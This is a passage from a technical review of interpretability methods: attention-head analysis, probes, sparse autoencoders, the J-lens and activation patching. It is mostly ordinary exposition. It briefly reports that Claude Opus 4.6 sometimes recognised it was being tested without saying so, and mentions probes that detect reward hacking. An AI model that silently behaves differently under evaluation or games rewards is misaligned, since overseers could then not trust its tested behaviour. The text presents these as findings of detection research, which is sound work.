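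The evidence for the two-step account is strong in small models. When researchers fed a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it, the induction heads still attended to the right places, although ordinary word statistics could not have helped. The model's weights also support the account. An OV circuit that copies should make its input token more likely as output, so the matrix linking input tokens to output logits should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative as positive ones. In the small models behind *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, every induction head had such a copying circuit, along with a QK circuit that matched the current token to the predecessors of earlier tokens. However, positive eigenvalues show copying only on average, and a matrix can have them and still make some tokens less likely to repeat.

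In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that larger models also contain induction heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens. When a word spans several tokens, these heads attend to the last one. They handle tasks such as translating a word, while the token-level heads are vital for copying nonsense. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

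### QK attributions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The account of induction in small models relies on tokens, but by the middle layers of a commercial model the residual stream contains much more. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues applied the sum over feature pairs to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and called the result QK attribution. Their earlier attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, had held attention patterns fixed. For a prompt about visiting Aunt Sally that ended in "Aunt", the graph showed "Sally" features leading to the answer "Sally", which explains almost nothing about why the model chose that name.

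The attributions showed that the heads that carried "Sally" forward gave high scores to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. An earlier group of heads had copied "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", as the two-step account predicts, but these heads matched first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." instead of just attending one position back. With "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches contributed independently. One paired "Mary" with "token after Mary", as in the small models, and the other paired features for names of aunts and uncles in both the query and the key.

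To test this account, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only where they entered the QK circuits of the relevant heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to make this change in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, perhaps because other heads start to attend when some stop. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

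A multiple-choice question gave a similar result. The model correctly answered that World War II ended in 1945, option B, because several heads attended to positions with a "correct answer" feature. These heads tended to attend to such positions in any context, but more strongly when the model had to answer a multiple-choice question. Moving the feature to a wrong option shifted the model's answer. The team could not fully explain why the feature marked 1945, because the ε terms obscured much of that computation.

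In another case, when the model checked the claim that a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others if they did not. Each group wrote a different result into the residual stream. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The team had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare, but found no clear sign of this. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, apparently without computing either sum.

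QK attributions explain the score for one pair of positions, but the attention weight also depends on every competing score. In the "Paris is in" example, a score of 16 gives "Paris" two thirds of the attention because "in" scores 8; if "in" had scored 24, "Paris" would have got about a quarter. Kamath and colleagues can list the scores at the other positions, but they have no automatic way to find which ones mattered. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to position, so some of what determines a score is not in the residual stream.

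### Four heads on ordinary text

QK attribution starts from a single prompt, and the same head may behave differently on another. Anthropic therefore built an interactive tool for examining a head's behavior across a large body of text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues used it to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*HeadVis*, 2026).

The easiest head to explain was an induction head that matched rhymes. In a poem, it attended from the last token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The strongest feature pair linked a sound at the end of a line with a line break that followed a similar sound. The OV circuit copied the line break, as in ordinary induction, so only the head's QK circuit was unusual. Other induction heads matched words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists. A standard score for finding induction heads misses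 these cases because it counts only exact repeats.

Earlier work had labelled another head a "line width" head, because it attends from one line break to the previous one and helps the model track how long a line is. HeadVis revealed two further behaviours. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends between the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which they varied most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters in every plot.

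Even for this unusually clear head, an explanation that worked on every example the researchers had examined gave the wrong rule. The maps and QK attributions both suggested that the year behaviour covered 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried one year after another in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

An "answer-selection" head, named for its role in multiple-choice questions, was harder to interpret. None of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question, and its queries and keys formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters. On ordinary text, the head matched content the model had marked as relevant with places where the model was about to use it, in settings such as dialogue, sentiment classification and quizzes. The features differed between settings and were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but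 the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues guess that this is one general behaviour, but they have checked only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on the rest.

They understood the fourth head only in part. It often attended between places and people, but from "Madrid" it unexpectedly attended more to Messi than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of them was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. This would happen about 20 per cent of the time if the head's attention did not depend on which country a city was in.

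The head's query and key matrices explain this result. Luger and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average similarity of 0.17. After the query and key matrices were applied, this fell to −0.47, while the similarity between a country and cities elsewhere was close to zero. The head therefore suppresses attention between a country and its own cities, which leaves more attention for the foreign city.

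The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from the "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently irrelevant "a" with a weight of 0.87. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08. An earlier head had attended from the "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written Zambian features at the position of the "a". The later head was responding to those features, which nobody could have guessed from the token alone. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with each of 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, well above the figure for Zambia but far below 0.87, so the mismatch between countries accounts for only part of the original attention.

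Luger and colleagues conclude that what a head does on a narrow task rarely matches what it does on text in general. They examined only a few heads in one model and chose some because they made good examples, so the cases can't establish how often the two differ. The cases do show how a head can get a misleading name. "Line width" and "answer selection" accurately described the tasks that researchers had chosen to study but left out most of what the heads did elsewhere. Anyone who switched off the answer-selection head to study quizzes would also interfere with the model's use of earlier content in dialogue.

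### Contrastive covariance and ACC++

HeadVis still relies on researchers to inspect examples and guess at patterns. Two methods from 2026 analyse the QK circuit more systematically, without a sparse autoencoder. Both use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of directions and ranks them by strength. In a QK circuit, each pair is a query direction and a key direction that produce a high score together. The matrix's rank is the number of pairs needed to reconstruct it, so a rank-1 interaction is a single matching rule.

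Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a feature the researcher chooses, such as belonging to the category the prompt asks about. They multiply every entry of a query by every entry of a key to get a matrix, and average these matrices over query-key pairs that match on the feature. Then they subtract the average over pairs that do not match. If the two sets of pairs are otherwise alike, the difference reflects only the chosen feature, and the singular value decomposition of that difference gives the feature's directions and rank. In an artificial task with known features, the method found the correct ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the features. When it had too few, the features overlapped and the results became unreliable.

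Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each category they tested, such as fruits or animals, had rank 1. They also gave the model lists of objects in boxes and asked which box held a particular object, such as the jam. Some heads combined two ways of finding the right box. One used the order in which the objects appeared and had rank 2 or 3. The other used the object's identity and had rank 9 or 10. Exchanging either component between two boxes' keys moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Part of the attention score remained unexplained.

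Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do not choose a feature in advance. Their method, ACC++, starts from a single case of one head attending to one token:

1. It breaks the residual stream at that position into the outputs of earlier heads and feed-forward blocks.
2. It measures how much each output contributes along each singular direction of the QK circuit. Every combination of an output and a direction is a candidate signal.
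3. It estimates how much each signal adds to the attention weight, taking competing tokens into account.
4. It removes the strongest signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

The removed signals explain why the head attended there, and ACC++ then repeats the procedure on the earlier heads that produced them. The method needs only one run of the model. For one task in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, it found circuits with an average of 85 components, down from 205 with an earlier version. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, the number fell from 688 to 87.

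The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". A well-known head in GPT-2 Small copies the right name whether it comes first or second, but ACC++ found that the head relies on different signals in each case. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the signals concerned more general features of sentence structure. The lesson from HeadVis therefore also applies within a single task, because a study that used only one word order would have described only half of the mechanism.

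Contrastive covariance can find only the features the researcher thought to look for, and badly matched examples would let other features affect the result. ACC++ assumes that singular directions correspond to something the model uses. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), a companion paper, defends this assumption. However, singular directions are always at right angles to one another, and a head that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles. ACC++ also stops tracing at feed-forward blocks, so it can show that a block sent a signal but not what caused the block to send it.

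Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe the signals, then tested whether each description fitted the text that activated its signal better than it fitted random text. By this measure, 63 per cent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in the similarly small Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in the much larger Gemma-2 2B. This is a lenient test, and *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) notes that automatic labelling can produce plausible explanations even for random features. Franco and colleagues call their descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive.

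The methods also differ in how complicated they make attention look. Most ACC++ signals used a single direction, whereas Lee and colleagues, using contrastive covariance, needed nine or ten for the identity of an object. This may be because ACC++ finds the directions that matter on one prompt, where the object is always jam, while contrastive covariance finds those needed across all the objects in its prompts.

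### Several functions in one head

The line-width head shows that a head may be the wrong unit to explain. Researchers call a head with several behaviours polysemantic, as they do a neuron with several meanings. A neuron writes in a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to determine which meaning applies, whereas a head can write each behaviour in a different direction, which lets later layers distinguish them without other heads. A head can therefore be polysemantic with or without superposition, and Luger and colleagues do not know which is true of the line-width head. They suggest replacing it with three new heads that each perform one behaviour and checking whether together they reproduce the original output, but they have not yet done this.

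### Is there attention superposition?

The opposite problem, attention superposition, arises if a model spreads one function over several heads that also do other things. A researcher who studied each head separately could then miss the function altogether. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues claimed "significant evidence" for attention superposition in *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 update from Anthropic. A year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected it occurs but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". The two teams share three members, so the difference is unlikely to come from a rivalry between them.

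The 2025 claim that functions spread across heads relies on an indirect comparison. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer, and allowed each feature to combine the attention patterns of several heads. They then trained a version that tied each feature to one head. To imitate the layer equally well, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and these were harder to interpret. In a related experiment on value vectors, describing two layers together took about half as many active features as describing them separately, which suggests that functions also spread across layers.

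The two statements do not strictly conflict, because there can be statistical signs that many features involve several heads even though nobody has worked out a single case in full. But the comparison is weaker evidence than the phrase "significant evidence" implies. A network that can combine heads has more freedom to fit the data than one that can't, and it would also do better if several heads performed the same function side by side. Jermyn and colleagues called this experiment only a "moderate update" in favour of superposition, and asked readers to treat their results like remarks at a lab meeting. Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. The heads that jointly track line width don't meet this standard, because each makes sense on its own.

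The closest thing to a direct demonstration comes from a much smaller model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any input and still works when an adversary removes combinations of the others. The parts in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, and even attention to the previous token was spread across heads. Heads are therefore probably not the natural units in that model. This does not establish whether the same is true of a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the fact that heads share functions does not show that there are more functions than heads.

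### Interactions of high rank

Even with the right units, some attention behaviour may be too complicated for a short list of matching rules. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from rank-1 interactions, each with one query direction and one key direction. They could not match the original patterns closely without using too many interactions at once. The reconstruction relied almost entirely on roughly a thousand induction features, including one for surnames and another for syllables in words that begin with C or K, and adding more features barely improved it. The team suspected that rank-1 interactions were unsuitable and began to try larger ones.

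Methods that describe a head's output have a similar difficulty. Several give each feature a single output direction, but an induction head can copy almost any token and so needs many directions. These methods therefore split one behaviour into many features, and a researcher has to recognise that those features belong together.

Luger and colleagues hope that most attention behaviours have ranks between 2 and 6, a range researchers have interpreted before. The object-identity component that Lee and colleagues found has a rank above that range. The answer-selection head's rank may be higher still, since the head seems to apply one general rule to many unrelated kinds of content. Nobody has yet written a testable description of that rule.

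## Decoding internal representations into concepts and words

Researchers can explain a head's attention only if they can name what is in the vectors it compares. In the "Paris is in" example, they had to know that one vector contained "a place comes next" and the other "capital city". But a residual stream vector is several thousand unlabelled numbers. Methods for labelling it differ mainly in the source of the labels, which can be the researcher, a dictionary learned from the activations, the model's own vocabulary, or a second language model that writes a description.

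### Linear probes

A probe starts from a question the researcher has chosen, such as whether a passage is in Spanish. The researcher collects passages with known answers, records the activation h at one layer for each, and fits

p = σ(wᵀh + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

p is the estimated probability that the answer is yes. w has one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the Spanish passages and low for the others, while the language model itself stays fixed. A simpler version skips this step and sets w to the average activation on the Spanish passages minus the average on the rest. Either way, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an activation extends along it.

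Probes take little enough compute to run on every token a model writes, and Goodfire's real-time detectors for reward hacking are small classifiers of this general kind. A high score is hard to interpret, however. A probe for parts of speech might succeed because the model represents whether a word is a noun. But the activation also contains the identity of the word, so the probe might have memorised that "cabinet" is a noun, in which case the model need not represent parts of speech at all.

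Researchers use a control task to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model's representations or the probe's own capacity to memorise. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Nothing in the language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a good score reflects memorisation by the probe. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. Suppose a large probe gets 97 per cent of parts of speech and 93 per cent of random labels right, while a linear probe gets 96 and 70 per cent. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its higher selectivity makes its result better evidence about the model. This is one reason researchers prefer simple probes.

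Even a selective probe may find information that the model doesn't use. A probe could probably detect in many layers that "Paris" begins with a capital letter, but the model may not use that information to answer "France". The training examples can also mislead. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer published on Hugging Face, warns that a direction found by contrasting two sets of examples may mix the intended concept with anything else that differs between them. If most of the Spanish passages were about football, w would partly detect football. Researchers have to change the activation, for instance by activation patching, and see whether the output changes to learn whether the model uses a direction.

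### Sparse autoencoders

A probe answers only the question someone thought to ask. A sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary from activations alone, without labels. In its simplest form, it computes

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d

x is the activation and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild it. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. f lists the strength of every feature, and it is much longer than x, with perhaps 50,000 entries for an activation of 4,000. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. Training minimises

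‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The reconstruction term, on the left, is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The sparsity term is λ times the sum of the feature strengths. Suppose all feature directions have length 1 and x has length 5. A feature that points in the same direction as x can rebuild it with a strength of 5, for a sparsity penalty of 5λ. Two features at right angles might need strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary with a separate direction for each thing that often occurs on its own, which researchers hope will be a concept.

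The penalty on feature strength also distorts the result. With λ = 1, the total is lowest when the single feature has a strength of 4.5, because a slightly lower strength reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. In all versions, a person or language model still has to name the features, usually by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly.

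Google DeepMind's disappointing 2025 result with these features came from a practical task, detecting harmful user requests. Ordinary linear probes outperformed classifiers restricted to a limited number of dictionary features, most clearly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. One likely reason for the gap is that a classifier that uses only f lacks any information the autoencoder left out of x̂.

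This is strong evidence against using a dictionary to detect a concept that a researcher can already name and illustrate with examples, because a probe can use all its weights to detect that concept. It is less relevant to exploration, where a researcher has no examples to train a probe on, and the team still considered exploration a good use of sparse autoencoders. Exploration can mislead, though, because a learned dictionary can contain features that the model lacks. For example, transcoders, a related type of network that imitates a block's computation, can learn a feature for a single example that appears often in their training data, even if the original model treats that example like any other.

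### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The model already has one fixed way of turning vectors into words, the matrix that converts the final residual stream vector into logits. The logit lens applies this matrix, W_U, to a vector h from a middle layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* tried this on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Lower layers gave words such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

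The logit lens often fails in earlier layers because the model does not represent a concept the same way throughout. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The team, from Anthropic, computed it separately for each layer ℓ:

1. They ran the model on a passage of ordinary text and recorded the residual stream vector at each position t.
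2. They calculated how a tiny change in each entry of that vector would alter each entry of the final vector, at the same position and all later ones. These derivatives form a table, the Jacobian.
3. They averaged the tables over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each.

In symbols, the result is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all passages, all t and all t′ ≥ t

To read a vector h from layer ℓ, a researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and then proceeds as with the logit lens:

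softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The output is a ranked list of words that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to produce now or later.

Averaging across passages separates a concept from how a model uses it in particular contexts. Suppose that strengthening one direction raises the logit for "spider" by 1 in each of ten passages. It also raises the logit for "eight" by 3 in the one about legs and the logit for "Halloween" by 3 in the one about costumes, but affects neither word elsewhere. The averages are 1 for "spider" and 0.3 for each of the other words, so the lens labels the direction "spider".

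An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a map for each layer but trains it to match the model's final prediction, so it predicts the answer too readily. Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods on a prompt that the model answered with "red" after an intermediate step identifying Mars as the subject. From early to late layers, the J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in earlier layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38 per cent of the way through the model.

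In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited, Nanda of Google DeepMind explains how fitting a map to the final layer differs from taking a derivative. The fitted map captures whatever usually accompanies an activation by the end of the computation, including conclusions that are computed only in later layers. The derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger those later computations.

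| Lens | What replaces the remaining layers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Mostly noise in earlier layers |
| Tuned lens | A map trained to match the final prediction | Skips intermediate steps and gives the answer |
| J-lens | The average effect of small changes | Names only concepts that have a single token |

Gurnee and colleagues also built six sets of prompts for which they knew the unstated intermediate step. The J-lens recovered this step more reliably than the other two methods on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two, including two-step factual questions. In most layers, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. The team considers this a strength because a method that predicts the answer well can hide the steps that led to it.

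### Replacing a spider with an ant

A readout that includes "spider" is still only a correlation. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the concept to reach its answer. Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction that the lens associates with it. With the vectors for "spider" and "ant" as the two columns of a matrix V, they computed

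c = V⁺h and h′ = h + V(c̃ − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V and is used to calculate how much of each vector h contains. c̃ is c with its two entries swapped. If h contained 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", h′ would contain 0.5 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the part of h at right angles to both vectors would stay the same. After this swap at all token positions, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

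The team repeated the test on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Sonnet 4.5 probably works out the animal before the number of legs. Swapping the animals took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers directly. If the animal swap worked only because the "ant" vector contained some "6", both swaps should start to work at about the same depth.

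The same replacement can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the matching answer ranked first only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present. Replacements between number words worked poorly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because its representation of them doesn't align with the vectors for single tokens.

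### How much of the activation this involves

Gurnee and colleagues define an activation's J-space component as the part that a few J-lens vectors can reproduce. They usually allow up to 25 vectors, because beyond about that number an extra one typically helps no more than a random direction would. In the layers they measured, this component explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. As *J-Space* points out, the share of variance doesn't measure the share of information, and a small component can still have a large effect on the output.

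The team demonstrated this with a probe. For each unspoken intermediate in 90 two-step prompts, they averaged activations over other prompts that implied the same concept, subtracted the average for all the concepts, and split the resulting direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. The success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6 per cent when the team also held the J-space part at its original value, so that later layers could not restore the concept there. Most of what the probe had picked up therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

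The researchers then suppressed the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Removing them across the widest band reduced accuracy on two-step questions from near perfect to near zero. Ordinary text prediction declined much less, and the model still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted answers from passages about as well as before. Its scores on translation, summaries, sonnets and analogies fell below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text stored what the J-space would otherwise have held.

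A more precise experiment used passages in Spanish. Replacing the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" made it identify the language as French and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. It still continued the passages in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often whether the model was answering questions about the language or continuing the passage, so the readouts alone could not have shown which task depended on that representation.

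While the model counted characters to break lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there changed nothing. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed an answer from 46 to 65.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space serves flexible reasoning and that automatic tasks bypass it, but the boundary is not that clear. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists simple factual recall among the tasks that do not involve the J-space. Yet suppressing the J-space also lowered scores on TriviaQA to below those of Haiku 4.5. Some trivia questions need several steps, which may account for part of the drop.

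The researchers also suggest that an "automatic" task could be defined as one that doesn't depend on the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks survive suppression would then be true by definition. To avoid this, they would need to predict which tasks will survive, and they concede that they have no general way to do this.

### Is it a workspace?

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, and that a small amount of information at a time enters a shared space from which all of them can read. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory's best-known neural version, assess the comparison and call the finding a landmark. They see parallels in the J-space's limited capacity, in the way many parts of the network read from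 it and write to it, and in the use of one representation for many tasks. Another parallel, that the model can report what the J-space contains, is partly due to the method, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words.

Dehaene and Naccache also list differences. The J-space consists of directions in the same activations that carry everything else, and has no units of its own. The brain sustains its workspace through recurrent loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. Twenty-five active vectors also seemed too many, since human working memory is usually estimated at three or four items, but further analysis reduced this discrepancy. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer.

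The two neuroscientists had also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the activation followed the proportions smoothly, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the model it settled close to one country or the other. The theory predicts this kind of switch, although the commentary still describes ignition as not fully demonstrated.

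They also inspired a test that used a passage implying France without naming it. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country. But when told to name a different country, the model said "France" about five times as often as it did before the vector was removed. A theory that suggests experiments like this is useful even if the analogy is loose.

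The commentary is not fully independent of the work it assesses. The commentators exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic while the paper was still changing, and Dehaene acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the commentary's first draft. Four other invited reviewers, who study the moral status of AI systems, thought the case for a workspace "not conclusive". Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has subjective experience, and Anthropic states that the results do not show whether it is conscious in the way people are.

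### Replication, noise and the J++ lens

In his review, Nanda sets the analogy aside and thinks that models have a working memory for intermediate results, which the J-lens can read. He also explains why output words should be a guide to this memory. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear whether either will be needed. A consistent direction for "basketball" is efficient because many later computations might use it, and one common use is to say the word. The direction for the concept therefore tends to align with the direction for saying the word.

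Nanda tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, with mixed results. The J-lens worked on multilingual prompts and misspelled words, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate one, the opposite of what Anthropic found. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, the model was too weak or the experimenters made mistakes, but he considers the core claims replicated. His results support the J-lens as a way to read activations, but the evidence that models reason through the J-space still comes mostly from Anthropic's models.

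Nanda expects many false positives and would use the lens to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them. Gurnee and colleagues report that they cannot make sense of some readouts and that readouts from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. They do not know whether the early layers lack such content or the lens cannot read it.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, attribute some of the noise to the J-lens's averaging, which gives every position in the text equal weight even though the derivatives at some positions are very noisy. Their J++ lens groups similar activations in each layer, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the results with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts. It also calculates the derivatives using a technique from an earlier variant, the R-lens, and filters out spurious words. The result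 is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens directly.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens recovers known intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. Their announcement gives no figures and presents the work as preliminary. Known intermediate steps are the right test because a method that discards poor readouts could otherwise look better without being more accurate.

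Less noisy readouts are still limited to single tokens. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. Nanda and two junior researchers found a hint that readouts may miss concepts that take several English tokens to express. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". This token appeared in the readouts at ambiguous points, such as the line break that first suggests a sentence is verse, and shortly before "song" or "poem".

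When the researchers subtracted the directions for four such tokens, Qwen became worse at recognising puns and verse. For example, it missed the pun in "a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and praised the egg's nutritional value. The researchers call the finding preliminary because they chose that example for its clarity and because removing the directions entirely had little effect.

### Decoders that write sentences

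A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. Some newer methods produce full sentences. In the simplest, a researcher inserts the activation into a prompt and asks the model to describe it. Activation oracles, which appeared in December 2025, are language models trained on cases with known answers to answer questions about an activation placed at a marked position in their prompt. In their strongest results, oracles recovered information that fine-tuning had put into a model and that appeared nowhere in the prompt, although they had never trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

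Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to find that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without saying so. Unlike an oracle, this tool doesn't need questions and known answers. One model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the original activation. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of feature strengths.

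Gurnee and colleagues warn that such decoders may confabulate, writing things with no basis in the activation. Language models are good at producing plausible text, so an oracle that detects only that a passage is about crime may still answer a question about the suspect's motive. Accurate reconstruction gives some protection, because an invented detail should make the reconstruction worse. But a description with the right topic and wrong details may still produce a close enough reconstruction. The J-lens can't combine words into a false account, though it can produce a misleading word.

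It is also hard to measure how often this happens, because researchers rarely know what an activation contains. Anthropic gave an automated auditing agent several of these tools in turn and compared the results. Nanda interpreted them as showing that the J-lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and matched natural language autoencoders in some settings but not others. However, he was not sure of the correct answers in the case studies, because establishing them would have required trusting the natural language autoencoders. He is somewhat reassured when the J-lens and a text decoder both indicate that a model has recognised a test, but he points out that both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, so they could share the same error.

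## Changing activations to test what causes the output

The swap of "spider" for "ant" changed a model's activations to test whether it used a concept. Most experiments of this kind are simpler and need neither a lens nor a dictionary of features.

### Ablation and activation patching

In an ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution and measures how the model's output changes. Zero ablation, the crudest version, sets the component's output to zero. This can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the information the component carries. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every text, later layers may depend on that constant part and may never have received a zero there during training. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which keeps the constant part and removes only what varies between those prompts.

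Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The experiment has four ingredients:

1. A clean prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".
2. A corrupted prompt that differs only in the information under study. If the second half reads "Mary gave a drink to", the right answer becomes "John".
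3. One activation, such as the output of one head at the last token. The researcher records it on the clean prompt and inserts it while the model processes the corrupted one.
4. One output measure, such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Anything that raises both names equally cancels out of this difference.

Researchers usually put the result on a common scale:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

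Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt, and 2 on the corrupted prompt with the patch. The effect is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so patching this one activation closes three quarters of the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it restored the clean value. The effects of different components need not add up to 1, because one component may work only through another.

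Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the model needs the original. If two heads carry the name "Mary", restoring either may be enough, even though the model can still answer when only one is corrupted. The choice of prompts also limits what the experiment can find. Both prompts above mention a store, so patching between them will not reveal which heads recognise it.

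### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

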